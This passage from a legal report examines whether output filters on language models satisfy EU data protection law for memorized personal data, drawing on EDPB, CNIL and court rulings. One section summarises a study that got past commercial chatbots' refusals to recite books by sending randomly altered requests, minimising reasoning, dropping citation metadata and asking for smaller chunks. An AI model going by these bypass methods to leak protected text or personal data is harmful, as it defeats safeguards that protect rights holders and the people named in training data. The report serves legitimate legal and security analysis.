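Wrong guesses are common too. With one set of prompts, a model with 1.3 billion weights wrote about 1,632 different email addresses per run, and only 27 of them were in the Enron data. Some of the rest may have come from elsewhere in the training data, but someone who wanted real addresses would still have to separate them from the invented ones.

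Models also retain facts without retaining any particular wording. Researchers built a database called GPTKB by prompting a frontier model for every fact it could produce about one subject after another. According to *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025), the database lists a religion for 81,675 subjects and a sexual orientation for 4,594, but only two phone numbers and one email address. In most of the sensitive entries, the detail is relevant to why the person is known. Even so, religion and sexual orientation are special category data, and a pattern rule that searches for phone numbers would miss all of these entries.

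Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, proposes a definition that covers such cases. Under this definition, a model holds personal data whenever someone can recover from it, by reasonably likely means and in any wording, a link between an identifiable person, a property and a value, such as a man, "employer" and the company's name. This fits the GDPR's broad definition of personal data, but it makes memorization harder to measure because a test for exact copies would miss most of these links.

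### Getting past the safeguards of commercial services

Unlike these studies, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested recent commercial chatbots with their safeguards on, though with novels instead of personal data. In August and September 2025, the researchers gave each of four models the opening words of a book and asked for the exact continuation. If the model complied, they kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words.

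Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied at once. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent random variants of the request, with capitals changed, words swapped and letters replaced by symbols, until the model complied. For the first Harry Potter novel, this took 258 variants with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel extracted | Cost of the continuation requests |
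|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

These are the best results for a much-copied book, and most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. The settings also differed between models, so the table doesn't rank the companies' safeguards.

The researchers got past output filters with small changes. After several requests, Gemini stopped returning text and cited a rule against reciting copyrighted material. It resumed when they minimized its reasoning and asked it to continue without citation metadata. Claude stopped refusing when they asked for 250 tokens at a time instead of 1,000. GPT-4.1 was more resistant and refused to go beyond the first chapter, but it sometimes granted a request it had refused earlier.

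The extraction rates are weak evidence about the father's address, which may appear online only once, while a bestseller circulates in countless copies. The simple changes that got past the filters could also work for his address, perhaps more easily, because it is only a few words long and needs no long recitation that might trigger a safeguard. Companies have since replaced these models, and a filter that looks for personal data works differently from one that looks for copied prose. Still, a company that relies on its filter has to show that such changes no longer defeat it.

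### Are the weights personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. It reasoned that a model stores fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them, and that neither refers to an individual the way a customer number does. It added that an answer matching a real person's details does not by itself prove that the model stored them, and that attacks that extract training data might take so much effort that the law should disregard them. On this view, people could not demand access, correction or erasure for the model's weights, but they could still assert these rights over a system's inputs and outputs. The developer would still need to train the model lawfully.

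This view suits output filters well because most of the remaining duties would apply at the output stage, where the filter works. It also avoids treating everyone who downloads a model as the controller of data about millions of strangers. However, the evidence on extraction weakens it. Chance could produce a plausible email address but not thousands of exact 50-token matches, and spending $200 to extract data is not a disproportionate effort.

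In December 2024 the EDPB rejected Hamburg's position that large language models store no personal data. It considers that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, and that information can relate to a person even when only software can read it. A model built to provide personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous. For every other model trained on personal data, supervisory authorities must decide case by case whether it is anonymous.

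Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if the risks of direct extraction and of disclosure through queries, including accidental disclosure, are both insignificant for every person in the training data. Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and any extra information that could help. They must also consider people who were never supposed to have the model, such as someone with a leaked copy.

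An output filter can affect only the chance of obtaining data through queries. In its list of measures that authorities should examine, the EDPB acknowledges that measures concerning outputs may lower this chance without changing the risk of direct extraction. Its other examples take effect earlier: choosing sources with less personal data, removing identifiers before training, and using differential privacy. If someone with the weights can extract the father's address, an output filter cannot make the model anonymous.

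A company must also prove its claim. The EDPB expects documents showing who tested the model, when, how and with what results. It regards a passed test as evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covered. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the company took effective measures, the authority may find that the company breached its duty of accountability.

### What copyright courts have decided

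Courts have reached conflicting answers to a similar question in copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that both the lyrics memorized in the model's weights and those in its answers were copies under copyright law. Ahmed and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

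A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The rulings differ partly because the Munich court had recognizable lyrics as evidence. Neither court was applying the GDPR, and copyright is narrower in one respect. A model might retain the fact that the father was the subject of the local news story without retaining any passage from it. Retaining that fact would probably not infringe the newspaper's copyright, but the fact could be personal data. The Munich reasoning therefore supports the view that weights can contain personal data, while the London ruling does little to refute it.

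### Personal data for whom?

Whether data counts as personal depends partly on who holds it, under the September 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The Court held that such data is not automatically personal data for everyone. It is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means reasonably likely to be used to identify the people. The Board could identify them, however, and the Court judged its duty to tell people about recipients from the Board's own position when it collected the data. The European Commission drew on this ruling for the narrower definition of personal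 data that the member states have since rejected.

A company that receives a model has only a weak argument that it resembles Deloitte, because Deloitte lacked the key, while anyone who can run a model can write a prompt. The developer's position is even weaker if it still has the training data, since it can check which answers are real.

The ruling probably helps the homework company more, because the company never holds the weights and receives only answers that have passed through the host's filter. If that filter works well enough, the company may have no reasonable means of obtaining the father's data from the model.

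### A filtered system outside the GDPR

France's supervisory authority, the CNIL, has developed this idea into the best official argument for filters. In July 2025, the CNIL (2025) announced recommendations and named robust filters around a model as one way to avoid processing personal data. Its detailed guidance covers systems built on a model that is not anonymous. If such a system is protected so well that nobody is reasonably likely to obtain personal data from the training set by using it, its use can fall outside the GDPR as far as the memorized data is concerned.

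Under the regulation, whether information counts as personal data depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. A person who can only type questions into a filtered chatbot has fewer such means than one who holds the model's weights. On this argument, a good enough filter would reduce harm and also help determine whether the law applies to that use at all.

The CNIL attaches demanding conditions:

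- No user, however malicious, may be able to reach the model itself or reconstruct it through the system by any means reasonably likely to be used.
- The measures as a whole must make the likelihood of extraction insignificant. Besides changes to the model's outputs, the CNIL suggests restricting access, encrypting the model, logging its use and requiring strong authentication.
- The provider must attack its own system and document the results. For a model on its own, the CNIL requires attack tests in most cases. For a system built around a non-anonymous model, it requires them in every case.
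- A provider that claims this status should give its customers enough documentation to check it.

The tests have to go beyond asking for an address. The CNIL lists attempts to make the system recite training data, to reconstruct records, to steal the model, and to work out whether a given person's record was in the training set (membership inference). A filter that masks names may give no protection against membership inference, because the attacker looks at how the model responds to a record and may not need the model to output it. However, Luo and colleagues tried eight membership inference methods on text containing email addresses and found them little better than guessing. The CNIL also expects the provider's analysis to consider known ways to bypass output filters. It is developing software called PANAME with France's cybersecurity agency and other partners to help companies test whether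 a model processes personal data.

It recommends starting with the easiest attacks. In one example, a hospital trains a model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports with the names removed. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical data is just as easy to extract, or try harder attacks to find out. A company that stops testing early must therefore assume that the attacks it did not try would succeed.

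### Hosted models and open weights

A hosted model has a reasonable chance of meeting these conditions because users see only its answers, and the host can filter every answer and limit how many questions each account asks. If the filter passes its tests, the homework company could run its chatbot without processing the father's data from the weights, though it would still process everything the girl types.

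The host would remain responsible for more because it holds the unfiltered weights, which its staff can query directly and which could be stolen or leaked. If the model is not anonymous, the GDPR still applies to it, including the duties to secure it, inform people and respect their rights. How much testing the system needs depends partly on who can use it. The EDPB accepts that an internal tool for a few employees may need less testing than a model anyone can use, and a chatbot open to every schoolchild clearly belongs in the second group.

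Open weights fail the CNIL's first condition because anyone who downloads the model has direct access to it and can run it without the filter, which is a separate program. Training the model to refuse doesn't solve this. The memorized text stays in the model, as Nasr and colleagues showed with ChatGPT, and users can often remove the refusals with further training. A developer that wants to release anonymous weights has to reduce duplication or identifiers in the training data, or train with differential privacy.

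A company can also download open weights and put its own filter around them. The CNIL allows for this possibility, since it discusses developers that share a non-anonymous model with a company that plans to enclose it in a protected system. The GDPR might then not apply to that company's customers with respect to the memorized data. It probably would still apply to the company itself, because the company has the weights on its own servers and can query the model without the filter.

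### How small is "insignificant"?

The EDPB gives no figure for an insignificant likelihood. Simple arithmetic shows why the standard is demanding. If each query has a probability *p* of revealing a certain item, and the queries are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* queries reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An event with a 0.1% chance per query has a 99.3% chance of happening at least once in 5,000 queries. Makhlouf and colleagues sent 5,000 prompts in each of their runs, and a run took about 45 minutes of computing time on average, so one determined person could easily send that many.

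A filter with recall *r* reduces the chance per query to p × (1 − r). The table starts from the same 0.1%.

| Filter | Chance per query | Chance over 100 queries | Chance over 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| 95% recall | 0.005% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 99% recall | 0.001% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 99.9% recall | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

A filter with 95% recall would be far better than many current detectors, but it would still leave the attacker a more than one in five chance of success. Limiting the attacker to 100 queries reduces that risk more than raising the filter's recall to 99%, which is a good reason for the CNIL to put access limits alongside changes to the output. Such a limit works only if an attacker cannot simply open more accounts. It also doesn't prevent accidental disclosure, since a popular service may answer millions of ordinary questions a day.

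In practice, the results of repeated queries are not independent, which can help either the filter or the attacker. If the father's address is on a blocklist, the filter will stop that exact form every time, even over 5,000 attempts. But if the filter doesn't recognize house numbers written out as words, it will miss them every time, and an attacker who discovers this needs only one more query. Average recall on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent person can obtain, and tests in which people try to defeat the filter are a better one.

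The likelihood must also be insignificant for every person in the training data, not just on average. The models revealed 2.1% of all the Enron email addresses, but 26.9% of those that occurred most often. A company that tested its filter on a random sample could easily miss the small group at greatest risk.

### When someone extracts data later

Because a system that passes every known test can still fail a new one, the CNIL recommends that providers regularly check their analysis against new research, prepare for a breach and give users a way to report problems.

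If someone extracts personal data from the model, the provider should prevent further use of the weakness and try to find out who, if anyone, has exploited it. It must consider whether a personal data breach has occurred under the GDPR and, if so, document it. If the breach is likely to put people at risk, the provider must notify the CNIL within 72 hours. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected, which may be difficult when it has no contact details for them.

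The CNIL says the provider may escape liability if it tested and documented its system properly, could not have foreseen the new attack, and responded correctly. In serious cases, however, the CNIL may order the provider to retrain or remove the model.

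## Models trained on unlawfully collected data

A developer may have a legal problem even if its model never reveals the father's address, because it may have had no legal basis for copying the pages that contained the address and training on them. An output filter operates only after the copying and training are done.

The main guidance on whether a filter can make up for unlawful data collection is the EDPB's opinion of December 2024. Ireland's supervisory authority requested it because the national authorities had no common position. The opinion guides those authorities but does not bind the courts.

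### Legitimate interests and the father's data

Most private developers would rely on legitimate interests. The first step of the test is to show that the interest is legitimate. This is easy, since the EDPB gives building a conversational assistant as an example of a legitimate interest.

Necessity is harder to show, because the EDPB considers processing personal data unnecessary if the developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves none. The developer probably wanted the sports club's page for its ordinary sentences and had no use for the treasurer's phone number. As one safeguard, the EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses in the training data with invented ones, which it says may suit language models well.

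A developer could reply that automatic masking misses many items and damages useful text about public figures. The strength of this reply depends on how well an alternative has to work. The EDPB refers to less intrusive alternatives that work "just as effectively", which favors the developer. But it also quotes an adviser to the Court of Justice who argued in 2008 that an alternative need only perform adequately.

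Filters may help a little here. The EDPB accepts that technical safeguards can help to show necessity even when they do not make a model anonymous, and it lists measures on outputs among these safeguards. However, it tells authorities to pay particular attention to the amount of personal data, which a filter does not change.

Filters matter most in the last part of the test, which balances the developer's interest against the father's interests and rights. The table shows how the main factors apply to his case.

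| Factor | The father's situation | Effect of an output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the data | Contact details and a local news story | None |
| Scale of collection | The developer copied much of the public web | None |
| Reasonable expectations | He has no relationship with the developer | None |
| Control over his data | He had no say before training | None |
| Disclosure by the model | A stranger could ask for his address | Lowers the risk |
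| Misuse of the model | A fraudster could have it write to him in the club's name | Lowers the risk if the filter also detects fraud |

Whether a person's details were public is relevant to how they could expect the data to be used, but it isn't decisive. The EDPB also considers where the developer found the data, the source's privacy settings, and whether the person knew the page was online. Mentioning AI training in a privacy policy is not enough by itself to make people expect it.

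Data collection can harm people even if the model never outputs anything about them. The EDPB warns that indiscriminate collection can make people feel watched and lead them to censor what they write. A filter on a chatbot they have never used would do little to reassure them.

Authorities also have to consider the people in the training data separately from the people who use the service. Filtering out the father's address therefore does little to settle whether the homework company may use his daughter's messages. Training on those messages would be harder to justify. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice doubted that Meta's interest in improving its product could override users' rights, particularly if the user is a child.

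### Filters as mitigating measures

If the father's interests seem to outweigh the developer's, the developer can try to change the result with mitigating measures, which are safeguards that reduce the effect on him. The EDPB names output filters as one example for a model in use. For the development phase, most of its examples take effect before training or give people more control:

- leaving out sources that are especially intrusive or could put people in danger;
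- respecting websites that object to scraping;
- waiting between collecting the data and using it, so that people have time to exercise their rights;
- letting anyone opt out in advance without giving a reason;
- letting people report that the model has reproduced their data, and explain how to make it happen again.

A developer could combine a filter with any of these. The last would improve the filter, because the developer would learn from each report something the filter had missed.

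A measure that the GDPR already requires does not count as mitigation in the balancing test. If tests show that the model readily gives strangers the father's home address, the duty of security may oblige the developer to block such answers, and blocking them would then not count. A filter that also withholds details the developer could lawfully disclose might count. Oddly, the more a model leaks, the more likely a filter is to be compulsory, and the less that filter can support the legal basis. Without the rule, though, a company could use its compliance with one duty to excuse its breach of another.

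The EDPB tells authorities to consider how likely harm is with the safeguards in place, so a filter that misses half of all payment card numbers should count for less than one that misses 2%. The EDPB does not set a numerical weight for filters.

### Filters added after training

Under the EDPB's guidelines on legitimate interests, a developer should carry out the assessment at the outset of the processing and record it in writing. A developer that has designed and tested a filter before training can include it in that assessment. The filter may then help establish the legal basis, provided the developer actually uses it and the training also passes the necessity test.

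A developer that trains first and adds a filter only after a complaint had nothing in place to protect the father from disclosure when it copied and used his pages, and the later filter can't change that. But the developer is still keeping the weights and running the chatbot, which may count as separate processing with its own assessment. The filter can count in the developer's favor in that assessment from the day it starts working.

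The developer can argue against too strict a view of timing because the father suffers no disclosure before the model is released, so a filter installed just before release protects him from that harm as well as one planned a year earlier. This is a good reason for an authority to treat the case less severely, but it doesn't show that the developer had a legal basis when it began, which the principle of accountability requires the developer to prove.

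### What authorities can order

An authority that finds unlawful training can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawfully processed data. If the company can't separate that data from the rest, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. US regulators have also ordered companies to delete models.

Any such order must be proportionate. The factors the EDPB lists are the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the technical and financial feasibility of the remedy, and the volume of personal data involved. A working filter could reduce the risk to people. If nobody can obtain the father's data through the service, deleting a model that cost hundreds of millions of euros may look excessive. But the EDPB's own example of how a company might remedy unlawful training is retraining, which deals with the cause.

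The effect on later use depends on who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data. The EDPB works through three situations.

**The developer runs the model itself, and the model retains personal data.** If the authority orders the developer to delete certain data, the developer can't keep using it in its chatbot. Otherwise, the authority decides case by case how far the unlawful training affects the service. If training and running the service have separate purposes, the service could have its own legal basis. If the developer relies on legitimate interests again, the unlawful training counts against the developer in the balancing test. The father had no reason to expect a service built on data that the developer should never have used. A filter can still reduce the risk to him.

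**Another company runs the model, and the model retains personal data.** The homework company would be in this situation if it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It would be responsible for the lawfulness of its own processing, and the EDPB would expect it to check how the developer made the model, including where the data came from, whether any of it came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found the training unlawful. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check must be. For some high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires the provider to declare that the system complies with data protection law. An authority may take this declaration into account, but it is not conclusive.

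Filters can count in the later company's favor here. The EDPB says authorities must give due consideration in the balancing test to filters or access limits that the developer added during development, that the later company cannot circumvent or influence, and that might prevent access to personal data or its disclosure. As with the CNIL's conditions, a hosted model can meet these requirements, but downloaded weights usually can't. A filter that the homework company installs itself could still count as an ordinary mitigating measure, but the company would have to show that it keeps the filter switched on.

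**The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** If the developer can demonstrate that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not affect its later use. Whatever the girl types is still personal data, but the company can process it lawfully despite the unlawful training.

This last rule comes closest to removing the effects of the unlawful training. An output filter alone does not make a model anonymous, but the CNIL's approach to filtered systems might help some customers. If their use of a well-protected system involves no personal data from the training set, they could argue that the unlawful training does not affect that use. The host could not make this argument because it still has the weights.

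Even if a developer cleans a model after training it on unlawfully collected data, the EDPB says authorities can still act against the original training, including with a fine or an order. National law may be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for instance, bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

### Health, religion and other sensitive data

Suppose the news story about the father mentions his heart operation. This is special category data, so legitimate interests are not enough to process it. The developer also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. None of them involves weighing interests, so a filter can't help by changing how the interests are weighed. The father hasn't given explicit consent, and he may not have made the operation public himself if a reporter heard about it from someone else.

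A developer that copies much of the web will collect many such details. In the 2023 Meta case, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition unless an exception applies. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), written by a privacy professional, concludes that a strict reading of Article 9 would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful.

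Developers can cite a more lenient 2019 judgment about search engines. The Court held that the prohibition applies to search engines too, but only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, so they must check a link when someone asks them to remove it. This duty to correct results after the fact resembles the work of an output filter. The comparison is limited, though, because a search engine leads people to pages that others have published, while an AI developer chooses which pages to copy and uses them to build a product.

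### Output suppression in the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to resolve this problem by amending the GDPR. A new Article 9(2)(k) would allow special category data to be used in developing and operating AI. According to a presidency note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, the exception is meant only for controllers that do not aim to process such data but end up with some.

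A new Article 9(5) would set the conditions. The controller must first try to avoid collecting the data. If the controller still finds such data in its datasets or model, it must remove the data. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the controller must protect the data from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties.

Blocking outputs is currently one of many safeguards a company may choose. This proposal would make it part of a legal condition for keeping certain sensitive data. It might also become the usual method in practice, even though it comes last in the proposal's order of measures. A developer can delete the news story from its dataset fairly easily, but removing what the model has learned from it may mean retraining, which a developer will nearly always be able to call disproportionate. According to ztfr.eu, there is little practical guidance on how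 to erase sensitive data from a trained model, and the proposal doesn't define "disproportionate effort" or "effective protection".

An output filter may not meet the Commission's condition. An employer might ask a chatbot whether the father would suit a job lifting heavy boxes, and the model might answer "probably not" because of the operation. The answer doesn't mention his health, so a filter would have nothing to detect, but the model would still have used the data to produce an output. Taken literally, the Commission's wording would require the developer to prevent this as well.

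Vats and colleagues found that common filtering tools also do badly on this kind of data, so a developer that relied on one would struggle to argue that the protection was effective.

A developer relying on the exception would still need an ordinary legal basis and would have to pass the legitimate interests test. The Commission proposed a separate Article 88c to confirm that AI development and operation can rely on legitimate interests.

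### The member states' version

The governments changed their minds about Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026 that they opposed it outright. A later draft moved its substance into a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no rule of its own. On 21 October, the governments agreed on a negotiating mandate that restored the provision as Article 88bis, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

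The table compares the two versions. The Council's column is based on Cornelißen's account of the mandate and noyb's description of the right to object.

| Issue | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests for AI | Confirmed in Article 88c | Confirmed in Article 88bis |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21, whatever the legal basis |
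| Sensitive data | Exception if the controller does not aim to process it | Exception only for incidental leftovers in the training data |
| When the data may stay | Removal takes disproportionate effort | Deletion is not technically possible |
| Duty if it stays | Protect it from being used to produce outputs or reaching third parties | Keep it from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties |

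The Council's version is stricter about when a company may skip deleting sensitive data. A draft from mid-2026 had allowed this when deletion was impossible or "manifestly disproportionate", according to ztfr.eu. The same draft required companies to check regularly that their safeguards worked and to document the results throughout the system's life. If the final law contains these duties, a company that relies on a filter would have to keep testing it against new ways of extracting sensitive data.

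The duty that applies when the data is not removed may be easier to meet under the Council's version. A filter can keep the father's operation from appearing in an answer, even though it can't stop the model from relying on that information. Whether a filter is enough will depend heavily on the final wording.

The mandate treats data with the names replaced by codes much as the judgment in *EDPS v SRB* does. It adds that such data becomes personal data again if the recipient passes it to someone who can identify the people. The mandate would also relax the rules on breaches. If someone extracts training data from a model, the developer would have to notify the authority only when the breach is likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72.

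### The dispute over the reform

noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from the Austrian privacy organisation led by Max Schrems, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb argues that companies' commercial interests would now generally override people's rights whenever AI is involved. The rule would reach people who have never used an AI company's services, and messages they wrote decades ago. noyb also dismisses the safeguards in Article 88bis, because they refer to duties that already apply.

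Whether noyb is right depends mainly on whether the balancing test survives. Cornelißen thinks it does, because Article 88bis refers to the existing provision on legitimate interests, which includes the test. ztfr.eu reached the same conclusion about the Commission's version and found no presumption in favor of AI developers. On this reading, noyb overstates the change, and developers would still need mitigating measures such as filters when the balance goes against them. If courts instead read the new article to mean that lawmakers had already done the balancing, developers would have less reason to adopt safeguards voluntarily.

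noyb's complaint about the safeguards is stronger. Article 21 already lets people object to processing that rests on legitimate interests, so the Council adds something only for AI processing on another legal basis. The Commission's unconditional right to object would have given the father more. Even that right has a practical limit, as ztfr.eu notes, because a developer has no obvious way to take one person's contribution out of a model after training.

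Latvia warned, in comments circulated by the Council of the EU, that an exception only for AI could undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality and fragment the law. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, asked for a clearer scope for the sensitive-data exception. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, reviewed the governments' first draft in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and welcomed the removal of several changes to the core of the GDPR, including the narrower definition of personal data. However, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, written months before Article 88bis appeared, warned that dangerous risks remained.

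Supporters of the reform stress legal certainty. The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, welcomed Article 88c in principle and described reliance on consent as barely workable in practice. A developer could hardly ask everyone named on the public web. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the governments for moving rules out of the law and into recitals, because this leaves more to the interpretation of regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. Another argument supports the sensitive-data exception. If nobody can clean a web-sized dataset completely, an absolute ban either stops such training or goes unenforced, while a duty to suppress outputs at least gives the father some protection.

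Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, although noyb counts Germany among the mandate's supporters. Germany's reported objections were more about trade secrets, cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment than about AI training.

The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position. Two of its committees published a joint draft in June 2026, which largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards for individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart in early October. Negotiations with the Council and the Commission can begin only once Parliament has settled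 its position, probably in February 2027. Until all three agree and the law takes effect, the current Article 9 applies.

### Italy's case against OpenAI

Italy's supervisory authority, the Garante, considered these questions in its investigation of ChatGPT. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. In December 2024 the Garante announced its final decision and a fine of €15 million.

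Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, found that OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an appropriate legal basis. OpenAI had also failed to inform people properly, to notify the Garante of a March 2023 data breach, and to check users' ages, which exposed children under 13 to unsuitable answers. The Garante fined OpenAI and ordered a six-month campaign in the Italian media to explain how ChatGPT uses data and how people can object. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and appealed.

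An output filter might have addressed part of the complaint about children, but it would not have addressed the legal basis. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not established a legal basis before it began training the model. On that reasoning, even a perfect filter added in 2023 would have come too late for the original training.

The reasoning now has little legal force, because the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's decision on 18 March 2026 on grounds of jurisdiction. The court did not rule on whether the training was lawful, so the annulment does not clear OpenAI's training or support the idea that later safeguards can repair a missing legal basis. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European establishment in one member state deals chiefly with that state's authority on cross-border matters. OpenAI set up its European establishment in Ireland in February 2024,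 after the Garante had opened its case but before it decided.

### Ireland's inquiries

Many of the largest AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission is likely to make some of the most important decisions on training. It does much of its work through supervision, questioning companies about their plans and recommending changes. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews this work from 2021 to 2025, including its advice on legal basis, the right to object and children's data.

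In 2024 the Commission also went to court over X's use of European users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected for this purpose between May and August. The agreement restricted the use of the training data itself, which a filter on Grok's answers would not have done.

Formal inquiries can end in fines or binding orders. The Commission opened one in September 2024 into whether Google had properly assessed the risks to people before developing its model PaLM 2. In April 2025 it opened another into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. Neither had led to a published decision by early 2026. The Grok inquiry is closer to the father's case because it concerns the legal basis for training on what people have put online. His connection to the developer is weaker than that of X's users to X, because they signed up for its service.

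## Requests to erase, correct or stop using personal data

The father can act before an inquiry ends. Suppose a neighbor tells him that the homework chatbot gave out his home address, and he asks the model's developer to erase his data. The developer's cheapest remedy is an output filter that stops the model from writing the address. Whether the filter is enough depends largely on how much a better remedy would cost.

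Article 17 of the GDPR allows erasure only on certain grounds, and the father has at least two. He can object to processing that rests on legitimate interests, and the developer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override his interests. He can also point to the news story about his heart operation, because the developer must erase health data that it processed without a valid exception.

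### Finding the father in the training data

The developer first has to find the father's data in the training set. The CNIL accepts that developers rarely need to know whose data is in a training set, and Article 11 of the GDPR does not require them to keep identifying details just to answer later requests. A developer that can show it is unable to identify the father may tell him so. He can then send more information, such as a username or the addresses of web pages that name him. The CNIL suggests, but doesn't require, that developers index the pages they scrape so they can look up such addresses.

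The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes one person's request to OpenAI. In June 2023, they asked the company for, among other things, a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used for training. The reply did not satisfy them, and in October they complained to the Dutch authority. The Irish Commission received the complaint in April 2024 and first wrote to OpenAI about it that September. OpenAI sent a copy of the data it held in October 2024, sixteen months after the request.

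In November, OpenAI said it had no index "like that of search engine" for finding people in its training data, but could search for a verified identifier such as an email address. It had found no match for this person's email address, and it acknowledged that such a search would not find everything about them. It also promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs. The person did not answer the authority's last message, so the authority treated the complaint as resolved without ruling on whether a search for one email address was enough.

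A search like this would miss the father if the club's page gave only his name and postal address. His name doesn't identify him uniquely because he shares it with a government minister. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which summarises findings by the federal regulator and three provincial ones, OpenAI gives access to training data only if it can verify that the data relates uniquely to the person asking. If someone has a common name and nothing else links the text to them, OpenAI says only whether the name appears. The regulators found that this fell short of Canadian law, given how much personal information OpenAI had collected.

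### Checking what the model holds

Finding the club's page proves that the developer trained on it, but not that the model memorized it. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of erasure and correction in machine learning, therefore concludes that the developer has to examine the model itself.

The CNIL recommends an internal procedure for this, with a list of carefully chosen prompts. The father can help by sending the prompt that produced his address. The developer can also give the model the first half of the news story and see whether it produces the rest.

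If the address appears, the model may have memorized or guessed it. The address may also have come from a web search the chatbot ran before answering, or from documents the homework company connected to the model. If it came from the documents, the father would have to take his request to the homework company, and retraining the model would not help.

If the address does not appear, another prompt might still produce it. A developer that cannot rule out memorization should say so, according to the CNIL. If the developer still has the training data, it should confirm that it used the father's data and that the model may have stored that data.

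Developers can test more systematically by planting invented records, called canaries, in the training data and later checking whether the model leaks them. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that this measures a model's general tendency to leak and may reveal little about whether it will leak one person's data. Only a company that controls the training can use the test.

These difficulties give developers an excuse to refuse requests. The CNIL says that a developer generally cannot, at present, find everything a model has memorised about a person unless that person supplies more information. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of this would create a dangerous loophole. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) takes a similar view in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, which says that controllers must assess case by case whether they can identify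 someone, and must offer people easy ways to provide more information. A developer that can recognise the father's details well enough to block them would struggle to argue that it cannot identify him in the blocked answers.

### Retraining first, filters second

The developer must respond within one month. It may take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, as long as it tells the father about the delay. Even three months is a short time to retrain a large model, and hardly any company would do it for one person.

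The CNIL still puts retraining first, because retraining on a dataset without the father's pages removes his data from the model itself. Developers may collect requests and deal with them together in a periodic retraining. If the next retraining comes after the deadline, a filter can protect the father in the meantime. A filter can replace retraining altogether only where retraining would be disproportionate.

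The CNIL decides what is proportionate by weighing the sensitivity of the data and the harm disclosure could do against the cost and feasibility of the remedy. Its example is a model trained on real insurance cases that reveals how much one person received for a claim. The developer must in principle offer that person a solution, even though they never objected to being in the training data. The father's home address is closer to this example than to the example of the public figure whose request a developer may refuse.

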